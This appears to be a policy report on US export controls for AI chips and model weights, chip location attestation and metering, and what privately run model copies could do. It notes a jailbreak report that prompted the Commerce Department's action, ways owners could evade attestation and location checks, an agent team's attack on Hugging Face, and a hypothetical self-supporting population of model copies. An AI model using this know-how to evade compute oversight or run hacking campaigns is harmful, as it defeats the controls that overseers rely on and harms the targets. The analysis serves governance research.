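BIS controls high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips in data-centre accelerators, under a separate part of the entry, 3A090.c. The control covers memory with more than 2 GB per second of bandwidth per square millimetre of area. A typical HBM3 stack delivers about 819 GB per second from roughly 120 square millimetres, or about 7 GB per second per square millimetre. A memory chip from an RTX 5090 delivers 112 GB per second from about 170 square millimetres, or 0.7 GB per second per square millimetre, so gaming memory is well below the limit. The control also excludes memory that a manufacturer has already packaged with a processor. It is meant to stop Chinese chip makers from buying the memory separately and adding it to their own processors.

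The H20 stayed under the thresholds in the same way as the gaming card. Its score is just below the 2,400 where one test in 3A090.b starts, and its density of 2.9 is just below the 3.2 the other requires. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it to get a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. The government set this requirement in a letter to Nvidia and never published it as a threshold. Later that year Nvidia replaced the RTX 5090D with a version that has 24 GB of memory and a quarter less bandwidth.

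BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, also takes memory bandwidth into account. The rule covers chips that score below 21,000 and have less than 6,500 GB per second of bandwidth. BIS used to presume that it would refuse licences to send these chips to China, but now decides case by case. The exporter must show that the shipments will not make American customers wait longer. Shipments to China may not exceed half of what the exporter has sold in the United States, measured by total score, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips first. The government also takes a 25% fee, according to JD Supra (2026).

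AMD's MI325X falls within the limits, with a score of 20,800 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB per second. Eight of them can hold K3 at its original precision. Although bandwidth is now a criterion for some licences, no licence depends on memory capacity. Applicants have to state how much memory each chip carries, but the rule sets no maximum.

### Chinese companies outside China

In November 2023, the US began requiring sellers to get a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company is. In January 2025, the Biden administration incorporated this requirement into the broader AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new rule, which left exporters unsure whether the older requirement still applied.

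BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, confirmed that it did. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added in June that this includes servers and other products containing the chips. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported an outsider's claim that Chinese-owned firms had acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips through the gap, but BIS has published no count.

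BIS's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), went further by requiring licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule also restricts renting chips remotely. Previously, a Chinese company could lawfully use chips in a foreign data centre even if it was illegal to ship those chips to the company, because BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export.

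A seller now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give Chinese companies access to chips with a combined score above 12 million, which equals about 758 H200s. BIS names both training and running advanced models as reasons for the rule, but the limit is far too high to affect a few private copies. It restricts large training runs and large commercial services. A Chinese customer could rent 94 servers with eight H200s each and run a copy of K3, in Unsloth's 861 GB version, on every server without exceeding the limit.

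### The brief control on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule was also the first US rule to put model weights on the export control list. BIS created entry 4E091 for the weights of advanced closed models, with a threshold of 10^26 training operations. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* warned cloud providers that helping a foreign company to train such a model could make them party to a violation if the weights later went abroad without a licence. K3 would have been exempt both because its weights are public and because, by the rough estimate given earlier, its training took about a fifth of the threshold.

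Most of the Diffusion Rule's requirements were due to start on May 15, 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), but days before that date the government announced it was dropping the rule. The rule's legal status stayed unclear for 18 months. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that the announcement was itself a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS had submitted it to Congress, according to Rosenbaum and Levitt's *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The November rule repealed most of the Diffusion Rule and, as Morrison Foerster notes, deleted 4E091.

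Closed weights are still subject to the general export rules, which restrict transfers to embargoed countries, blacklisted companies and weapons programmes. Under the January rule on H200-class chips, a cloud company in China that receives the chips under licence also needs BIS's agreement before it passes weights trained on them to anyone not named in the licence application. This condition does not cover weights trained elsewhere and run on the chips.

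The regulations do not cover published weights, because they exempt technology and software that the public can obtain without restrictions on passing it on. Posting a file on an open website is enough to meet that test, so a controlled file stops being controlled once its developer uploads it there. Congress or BIS could try to require a licence before publication, but American courts are very reluctant to let the government demand permission before someone publishes. Such a requirement would not have applied to K3 in any case, because K3 came from China and export law governs what leaves the United States.

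### What Commerce did to Anthropic in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to an October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The models became available again on July 1. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic probably had no reliable way to tell foreign users from American ones, which would explain why it withdrew the models for everyone.

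Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says that a report from Amazon about a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) apparently triggered the decision. It criticises the decision as arbitrary, because the decision wasn't based on a formal test or agreed threshold, and argues that export law was never meant for this purpose.

The legal basis is doubtful. It can't have been 4E091, since BIS stated in November that it had never enforced the Diffusion Rule. Claude's users also receive only text, not weights or code. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export if they cannot download it. Commerce can require a licence for a particular export by writing to the company, as it did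 with Nvidia's H20, and this power would fit the events of June. But Commerce would still have to show that answering a foreigner's question is an export.

An executive order from earlier that month set up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models and expressly created no licensing. Before the action against Anthropic, Just Security had argued that compulsory licensing would need a statute, and that the order cited none. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only", and Lawfare describes it similarly.

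The measure worked because Anthropic could switch off its own service. Nobody could carry out the same order for downloaded copies of K3 or, according to Anthropic, for Claude on the Pentagon's networks. The administration left open models out of its framework. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

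### How many chips get through anyway

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is about 2% of the world's frontier AI chips by Epoch AI's count. At 24 chips per copy, as assumed earlier, the smuggled chips could hold nearly 19,000 copies of K3.

The number is uncertain because it depends heavily on estimates of undetected smuggling. According to Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology whom Tavenner interviewed, indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together give a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, then use statistical models to estimate how much went undetected. If half of all smuggling goes undetected, the true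 total is twice the known amount, and if 90% does, it is ten times as much. CNAS's estimate for 2024 alone ranged from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand.

Individual prosecutions cover a small part of this. In December 2025 the Department of Justice announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s that they had exported or tried to export. At about $31,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips, or 1% of the estimate. A much larger case may be pending. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that members of Congress are looking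 into whether officials mishandled a chip-diversion investigation.

Feldgoise argues that smuggling is hard to stop because most of the chips are made outside the United States, where American police have little reach, and because a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it gets to its user. BIS relies on trade data, intelligence, tips from industry and inspections abroad. The proposed Chip Security Act would add checks on where chips are. Feldgoise thinks complete prevention is impossible and the realistic aim is to break up large smuggling rings. This enforcement is not designed to find a buyer who wants eight chips for one private copy of a model.

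### Chips already abroad, and chips made in China

Export licences apply to transfers, so they have little effect on chips that have already arrived. BIS said in its May guidance that genuine data-centre operators who otherwise follow the rules could keep using and servicing the chips they already had. The November rule, however, covers some installed hardware. An operator that starts renting more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies needs a licence, even if the original sale was lawful. Operators that were already doing so have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. An owner who switches from editing video to running K3 on the same lawfully acquired machine transfers nothing, and so needs no new licence.

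US rules also cover many chips that never enter the United States, because most advanced factories use American tools or software. A Taiwanese factory therefore needs a licence to make an advanced AI chip for a Chinese designer. BIS presumes that any advanced processor from such a factory is a controlled data-centre chip unless the manufacturer shows otherwise, for instance by certifying that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. That limit rises in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory, and the November rule gives some designers fewer ways to overcome the presumption.

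These rules largely do not cover chips that Chinese companies design and make in China. The United States can slow production of these chips by withholding manufacturing equipment and high-bandwidth memory, but it cannot require licenses for their sale inside China. The chips are also unlikely to appear in American sales records, which makes them harder for foreign inspectors to count.

The EU's export list also covers some high-performance computers. It exempts software and technology "in the public domain", which has much the same effect for open weights as the American exemption. China restricts exports of certain algorithms, such as those that personalise recommendations, but Moonshot still published K3 for anyone in the world to download.

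## Can chips prove where they are and what they run?

An export licence names a buyer and a country, but it can't show where the chip is a year later. Nvidia's chief executive told senators on December 3 that he believes smugglers are getting computers with his company's chips into China (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Some lawmakers and researchers therefore want evidence from the chips themselves. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank IAPS, separates three things to check: where a chip is, who uses it and what they use it for. Current technology is best at checking location, and it mostly works only if the owner cooperates.

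### How attestation works

Attestation is a chip's signed statement about its identity, its state or the software it has loaded. It relies on pairs of keys. A secret key produces signatures, and anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't produce one. The process has four steps:

1. During manufacture, the maker gives each chip its own secret key, which never leaves the chip. The maker also signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to one of its chips.
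2. When the machine starts, permanent code in the chip measures the next piece of software before running it. The measurement is a hash, a checksum that changes if even one byte of the software changes. That software measures the next piece, and so on.
3. A remote party, the verifier, sends a random number that it has never used before. The chip puts this number and the measurements into a report and signs it.
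4. The verifier checks the signature, the certificate and the random number, and compares the hashes with those of approved software.

In symbols, the chip computes

signature = Sign(secret key, hash(chip identity, measurements, random number))

The random number shows that the chip signed the report after the verifier asked for it. An old report, signed before the owner changed the software, would contain the wrong number.

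A valid report shows that a particular chip started with particular firmware, the low-level software that operates the chip. It can also identify a program, if the chain of measurements extends that far. Identifying a model takes another step, because an inference program such as vLLM can load any weights. The program would have to hash the weights file and add the result to the report. Hashing Kimi K3's 1.56 TB of weights would take about 13 minutes at 2 GB per second.

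A report from one chip cannot show what other chips are running. A company with two servers could run K3 on one and still prove that the other runs an approved translation model. To establish that nobody in a country is running K3, a verifier would need reports from every machine able to run it, and therefore a complete list of those machines. No such list exists even for data-centre chips, and about a million of those would probably remain untraced after the search that Koopmanschap and Barten describe.

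### Which devices can do it

Confidential computing, which Cirrascale's Gemini server uses to protect Google's weights, also lets a cloud customer keep data from the machine's owner. The main processor encrypts the program's memory, the graphics chip blocks outside access to its own memory, and the two encrypt what they send each other. Before the customer sends any data, both processors supply signed reports, a step called attestation. Nvidia introduced confidential computing for data-centre graphics chips with the H100.

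Confidential computing helps an inspector only if the customer agrees to share the attestation report and that report identifies the program. A cloud provider can't look inside a confidential session, so it learns less about what its customer is running than it would on an ordinary server.

Phones and recent Macs have a secure enclave, a small protected processor that guards keys and passwords. Many PCs have a comparable security chip called a trusted platform module. Both can produce reports that attest to the device's identity and its start-up software or operating system. But a large model runs on the device's ordinary processors, and the reports don't normally list the programs the owner has opened, so a Mac Studio running K3 would look the same in them as one used to edit video.

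Neither gaming cards such as the RTX 5090 nor most data-centre chips older than the H100 support confidential computing. Microcontrollers have even less protection. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that found strong countermeasures too computationally demanding for them, though some can still check their software at start-up. Physical attacks on secure hardware have succeeded, and the paper cites numerous studies in which researchers bypassed the isolation around models on users' devices.

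### Measuring distance by delay

A chip can't usually sense where it is, but a verifier can limit how far away it is by timing its answer. No signal travels faster than light, so

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip answers the verifier's random number within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,500 km of the verifier's server. It is usually much closer, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and cables rarely run straight. Each millisecond the chip spends on its signature also adds 150 km to the limit. A chip can seem farther away than it is by answering slowly, but it can't answer a random number before receiving it. The signature ties the answer to one chip's secret key, so this method depends on attestation.

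IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) describes such checks as harder to fake but less precise than satellite positioning. Dorsey reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) that developers have demonstrated them on Nvidia H100s.

The precision required depends on the country. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur, and the mainland is farther, so a chip that responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds can't be in either place. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a chip would have to respond to a server there within about 0.9 milliseconds to rule out China.

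According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. To place a chip within that distance, a single server would need to receive its answer within 0.2 milliseconds. Even that accuracy wouldn't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. Location verification also couldn't show who was using the chip, which matters when a Chinese company rents a machine in Malaysia over the internet.

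### What CSET found

In October 2026 CSET published *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen. Feldgoise told Tavenner that they compared physical inspections, inspections by post and by video, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation can use satellites, the networks a chip connects to, or signal delay, which the report calls ping-based verification. The researchers required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

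The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of these two methods. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks, probably because inspectors have to travel for every visit, while a network of trusted servers can repeat its checks cheaply once it is running. The result ranks the two methods but doesn't show that either is worth its cost. Feldgoise expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks it's impossible to know how much smuggling they would deter. CSET concludes that the best system would probably combine ping-based checks with a small number of physical inspections.

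Nvidia already has such a tool, Fleet Intelligence. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it uses signal delay and data from the servers to judge whether chips are where they should be. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia said on November 30 that it would require non-American "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use the tool. It covers more than 100,000 chips, or about 0.5% of the world's frontier AI chips by Epoch AI's count.

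The requirement is still vague. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no start date, list of chips or penalty for companies that refuse. The tool's attestation works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, although the older H100 can sign reports for confidential computing. The announcement doesn't affect ministries, banks and private owners that run their own servers, because they are not neoclouds.

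### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would legally require location checks. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes Cotton's bill as covering chips classed under export entries 3A090 and 4A090. If the final text keeps that definition, it will leave out the Jetson Thor and the Mac Studio, which score too low for those entries. Like the export rules, it would not apply to an American company's own server in the United States.

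In mid-November 2026, Congress was negotiating the Chip Security Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that it almost always passes. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a critic without legal training, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March. That version requires only one security mechanism, which the Commerce Department chooses. The mechanism can be based on software, firmware, hardware or physical security, so on-site audits and ping-based checks both qualify.

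Rehman compares the deadlines with those in the original bill. The last column assumes that the bill becomes law in December 2026.

| Requirement | May 2025 bill | March 2026 text | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A security mechanism for every covered chip sent abroad | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| A rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| An assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
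| A requirement to use the stronger mechanisms | Compulsory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

Rehman also objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits but not random ones, which gives owners time to prepare. The text makes it optional to record every exported chip's location and user, although such a record could later help verify a treaty.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review interview with Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill. Foster said Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in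 writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

Foster has an interest in the bill's success, but Nvidia's announcement less than three weeks later supports his account. A company can hardly call location checks impossible while requiring its customers to use them. The association has a better case that the checks are untested, since a demonstration on H100s and a tool for cooperative customers don't show how well they work on millions of chips, or against smugglers. The committee's text partly addresses this objection by requiring only techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law, though that wording also lets Commerce settle for a weak mechanism.

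Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes the more basic criticism that a chip's location does not show how it is used. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company's customers or train a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, agrees that a ping-based check reveals only a chip's approximate region and not which models it runs, and presents this as a privacy protection. The bill could therefore help find a smuggled server but would not reveal that a lawfully exported one was running K3.

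### When the chip is offline

A disconnected chip can't answer a ping. The authorities can treat a missing reply as a warning and investigate, or the chip's designers can make it stop working unless it regularly receives new permission.

The March text takes the first approach. Exporters would have to tell BIS, the export control bureau, whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. But the air-gapped servers that Google and others sell are designed not to communicate with outside networks. Suppose that smugglers have taken 2% of a million exported chips and none of these send a signal, and that 5% of the rest send none because they are isolated, broken or in storage. BIS would receive warnings about 69,000 chips, only 29% of them smuggled. With eight chips to a server, it would have about 8,600 servers to investigate. Transformer's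 *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained.

Registering isolated machines in advance would reduce false warnings. Inspectors could then check them in person, since attestation doesn't need the internet. An inspector can connect a laptop by cable, send the random number and collect the signed report. This works only if the inspector knows the machine exists and the owner lets the inspector in.

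The second approach uses an offline licence. The chip produces a random number, which the owner takes to the licensing authority on a drive. The authority signs a short message containing that number, the chip's identity and an allowance of computation. The chip checks the signature against a public key in its permanent memory and runs until it has used up the allowance. A licence built into the chip would apply to every program. Google's connected version of Gemini already stops after half an hour without contact, but that limit applies only to Gemini, and the same server could still run an open-weight model.

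Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes three ways to build such a meter. The researcher Petrie proposes spreading 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which checks the licence and can switch off part of the circuitry. Each block would need under 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up at most 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. Having so many blocks provides redundancy, but no single enclosure protects them all.

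Petrie and colleagues also propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. A separate "guarantee processor" sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and monitors all instructions and data entering or leaving the chip. It could enforce different rules over time, such as a cap on operations or a requirement for a valid licence. A single enclosure is easier to harden, but one successful attack defeats the whole system. Nobody has published how much the monitoring would slow the chip.

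The cheapest option is to adapt the counters that already track operations, memory accesses and power on H100s. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a hostile owner, because engineers designed the counters to find faults and because firmware can access them.

A meter that counts operations would barely restrict a private copy of K3. An eight-chip B300 server generating 111 tokens a second for one user performs about 6 × 10^19 operations in a month. At full speed, it could perform that many in under an hour. A licence for the number of operations the server can perform in a month at full speed would therefore let the user generate text at that rate for about 64 years. A limit on running time or memory accesses would suit inference better. An expiry date would also work, but only if the chip had a clock that its owner couldn't change.

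The table gives Ansari's readiness ratings for the five monitoring mechanisms and adds whether each would help with one isolated private server.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Helps with an isolated private server? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing and usage records | Currently deployable | No |
| Recognising AI work from power use and chip activity | Currently deployable with cooperation, near-term against evasion | Only if the owner installs it |
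| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | No |
| Monitoring electricity use | Currently deployable for coarse detection, near-term for identifying AI | Rarely, because the load is too small |
| Metering inside the chip | Requires R&D | Yes |

Metering inside the chip is the only one of the five that would work on an isolated machine without the owner's cooperation, and it is the least developed. Another study that Ansari cites found no working prototypes. He also counts hardware-based enforcement among the least mature mechanisms. He argues that such devices can be breakable as long as tampering leaves evidence that an inspector would find. International nuclear inspectors use seals this way, but a seal on an isolated server is useful only if someone comes to check it.

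Foster plans to go further than the Chip Security Act. According to Newsroom America, he intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip, with a check before the chip can connect. That check would not affect a chip that never connects, so to cover isolated servers the bill would also need a licence that expires even when the chip is offline.

### How long will older chips matter?

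A law cannot add a tamper-proof meter to a chip already installed in a server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such a meter, and that it would take another four years to become widespread. If they started in January 2027, the first chips with meters would appear between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and such chips would be common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

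Chips sold before then would keep working for years. Cloud companies typically write off servers over five or six years, but the hardware often lasts longer. If 5% of chips failed each year, 60% would still work after ten years; if 10% failed each year, 35% would. A server bought just before meters arrived could work until roughly 2038 to 2040, and one bought while meters were still spreading could last into the 2040s.

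The gap is shorter for location checks, because Blackwell chips can already sign the reports that Fleet Intelligence uses. Exporters are still allowed to sell older-generation H200s, so chips outside that system could remain in use until the mid-2030s. None of these proposals covers Macs, and gaming cards would need new hardware to support confidential computing.

An old server will fall further behind the best data centres every year, but the models it can run will probably improve, as they have on gaming cards. Commercial operators will retire it once newer chips produce more text per unit of electricity. A private owner who wants to run one copy of a model has less reason to retire it, because electricity is a small part of an eight-chip server's cost. Retired servers will reach the second-hand market, where more people can afford them.

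Waiting also makes a universal meter less likely. Ansari notes that hardware rules are practical only while a few companies make most advanced chips, and that this period may be about as long as the development would take. The United States could require meters in chips from Nvidia and AMD, but China would have to agree before Chinese manufacturers put them in theirs.

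## How much could a few hidden copies do?

A privately owned eight-chip server could still be running a strong model in the 2040s, with no meter inside it and without any inspector knowing about it. How much that matters depends on what a single server or desktop can do.

Some researchers think that access to a good model matters more than the amount of hardware. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called compute thresholds "shortsighted" because small models kept overtaking much larger ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily outperformed BLOOM 176B, which has 22 times as many parameters. Ansari reports a stronger claim by Alexander (2026) that capable open-weight models are an "efficiency shock" and that control over compute is now partly obsolete, because people can use a strong model without going through a few cloud providers. Even Sastry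 and colleagues (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*) expected AI to become "somewhat less governable" each year as training needed less hardware.

Others think that scale is still decisive, because the strongest results take many copies and long computation. Barnett (2026) worries in *The Closing Window* that small clusters could run dangerous models, but concedes that dangerous amounts of run-time computation may be feasible only on large, monitored clusters.

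### When the gap closes and when it doesn't

Both sides can be right, depending on how they measure ability. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a rich developer with one on a fixed budget. Better chips and algorithms multiply the poorer developer's effective compute by a each year. The richer one also spends more each year, so its compute grows by a larger factor, b. After t years,

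gap = P(b^t × C) − P(a^t × C)

where C is the starting compute and P the performance it buys. If P has a maximum, as a percentage score does, the gap eventually shrinks to zero. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) had already argued this for test scores. If P has no maximum, the gap usually persists.

Suppose one model makes a mistake in 1% of steps and a better one in 0.1%, and any mistake ruins the task. On a ten-step task the difference is small, since the weaker model succeeds 90% of the time and the better one 99%. But the weaker model has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, while the better one has the same chance of finishing a 693-step task. Similarly, a cheap phone can beat any human at chess but still lose to a larger computer.

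The result applies to the long run, and the gap may widen for years before it closes. Fogelson and colleagues also leave open what happens when the side with more compute uses the extra to do more tasks, which is the advantage a data centre has over a few private copies.

### Ord's argument

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, considers what happens if developers improve models mainly by letting them compute for longer on each request. He cites an estimate that ten times more run-time computation can help as much as three to ten times more training. In his example, training stalls at about the level of GPT-5 while run-time computation grows a hundredfold, so a given number of chips can run only 1% as many copies. A thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay to run the model, which is the main expense in this scenario. Stolen and published weights are therefore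 less valuable to anyone without a lot of hardware.

Ord makes an exception for someone who needs only a few very good answers, such as a person seeking knowledge about chemical or biological weapons. He suggests that a model trained with 10^24 operations might match one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much computation at run time. If an ordinary answer takes 1,000 tokens, such an answer would take 10 million, which a desktop generating 20 tokens a second would need about six days to produce. Its owner could wait that long for one answer but not for a thousand. Performance also tends to level off as run-time computation increases. In an earlier version of the paper, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord doubts that a GPT-4-level model could make good use of 100,000 times more computation.

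Heavier use of run-time computation would not make oversight easier. Ord points out that companies can spread this work over many smaller sites, which weakens data-centre monitoring, identity checks and export controls.

The argument also depends on how developers use computation. They can run a model for a long time on each problem, then train a new model to give the same answers directly. This puts the ability into the weights and makes the weights file more valuable. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. Its rating was 5,185 when it searched through possible moves and 3,055, still a professional human level, when it didn't.

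Qwen3.8-27B shows both effects. It far outscores its predecessor of the same size, so the file itself has become more valuable, but it loses half its score on harder tests when the user turns reasoning off.

Longer runs help much more on some tasks than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute gave models far more tokens than testers usually allow, counting both what the models read and what they wrote.

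| Type of task | Increase in token budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult medical questions | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points higher |
| Software engineering | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points higher |
| Research-level mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 12 points higher |
| Hacking exercises | up to 50 million | all ten models still improving |

Ord's argument is therefore strong for hacking and mathematics but weak for medical advice. It may also weaken over time for tasks of fixed difficulty, because newer models needed fewer tokens for the hacking exercises they could solve.

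### One desktop against a team of agents

Agents in 2026 often work in large teams. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic used a team to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof took about six billion output tokens from a model comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. The agents ran largely on their own for eleven days, according to Anthropic's technical account.

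A desktop that writes 20 tokens a second produces about 1.7 million tokens a day. The table compares this with the output of other machines and of a team of 500 agents in a data centre, each writing 50 tokens a second.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Tokens per day | Time to write 6 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One desktop copy of a large model | 20 | 1.7 million | 9.5 years |
| One gaming card with a 27-billion-parameter model | 100 | 8.6 million | 1.9 years |
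| One eight-chip B300 server, 100 agents | 2,000 | 173 million | 5 weeks |
| Data-centre team, 500 agents | 25,000 | 2.2 billion | 3 days |

The server's figure is an estimate for Kimi K3. Reading the weights and the agents' caches would limit the server to about 4,000 tokens a second in total, and the table uses half of that.

The team writes 1,250 times as much as the desktop but about 12 times as much as the server, so what a few hidden copies could do depends heavily on the hardware. A desktop could not repeat the Fermat project in any useful time, but one server could write as many tokens in just over a month. An open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has since matched Fable 5.1 on one index, although that doesn't show it could finish the proof.

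A desktop could handle smaller projects. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* describes a system of several agents that used 7 million tokens and 110 minutes on one problem from a university mathematics contest. The desktop would need about four days to generate that many tokens.

Working in parallel mostly saves time. Anthropic's reasons for running several agents at once are that a single agent can do only one thing at a time and that separate agents can specialise. One copy could take on the same roles in turn, but it would be slower. The delay would matter a great deal against defenders who are repairing their systems, though little when working on a proof.

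### Which harms need the most computing power?

The table lists five kinds of harm in order of the computing power they need. The hacking estimate assumes that a tenth of the tokens are output and that the desktop reads the rest at 238 tokens a second, the speed of Ziskind's Mac cluster.

| Harm | Computing power | On one desktop | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice to one person | Thousands of tokens | Minutes | Indirect |
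| Fraud or disinformation campaign | One to ten older chips | Feasible | Simulation |
| Sustained hacking of one target | 50 to 100 million tokens per attempt | 5 to 10 days per attempt | Direct, but from exercises |
| Automated AI research | Probably billions of tokens, plus experiments | Years | Analogy |
| Self-supporting population of copies | Many servers | Impossible | No known case |

The placement of advice is based on the medical questions, where all six models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens. A desktop would take at most 13 minutes to generate that many. But medical questions are only a stand-in for dangerous ones, and helping someone through months of laboratory work could take far more tokens. A small model may also lack the necessary facts, however long it runs. Fogelson and colleagues list guiding a novice through key steps towards a weapon as a danger that may need only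 a fixed level of ability, beyond which more computing power would add little.

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) broke real fraud and disinformation campaigns into tasks and measured the computation each task needed. His cases included a botnet active around the Brexit referendum and a business email scam. Most of the estimates were within the capacity of a single Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, or a Mac with Apple's M2 Ultra. Ten V100s had more than enough capacity for even the highest estimates. Lowering compute thresholds would not help much, because the ordinary business and academic workloads he measured needed more computation than the campaigns did.

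Puri assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for such campaigns. He cites a study in which models with as few as 7 billion were more politically persuasive than a human comparison group, but the study did not test a whole campaign. The operator would also need accounts and a way to reach victims, and websites and banks can detect both.

Hacking needs more tokens. In the longest exercise, a 32-step attack on a practice network, three of the five models were still improving as they approached 100 million tokens. These results probably overstate how well the models would do against a real target, because the software told them when they had succeeded and a real target might have active defenders. One desktop could make perhaps three to six such attempts a month, while a team of agents in a data centre could attack hundreds of organisations at once. The Hugging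 Face attack involved 700 agents, but it is unclear how many it required.

The evidence on automated AI research is much thinner. Barnett argues that a model able to do such research could bring rapid progress through inference alone. If the work resembled the Fermat project, it would take billions of tokens. It would usually also require experiments, because a new training method has to be tried out, whereas a proof checker can verify mathematics with little compute. Four M5 Ultra Mac Studios would need about eight months for a training experiment of 10^22 operations, and an eight-chip B300 server would need about six days. One private server could therefore contribute to research on small models, but it could hardly compete with a frontier laboratory except on discoveries that needed few experiments.

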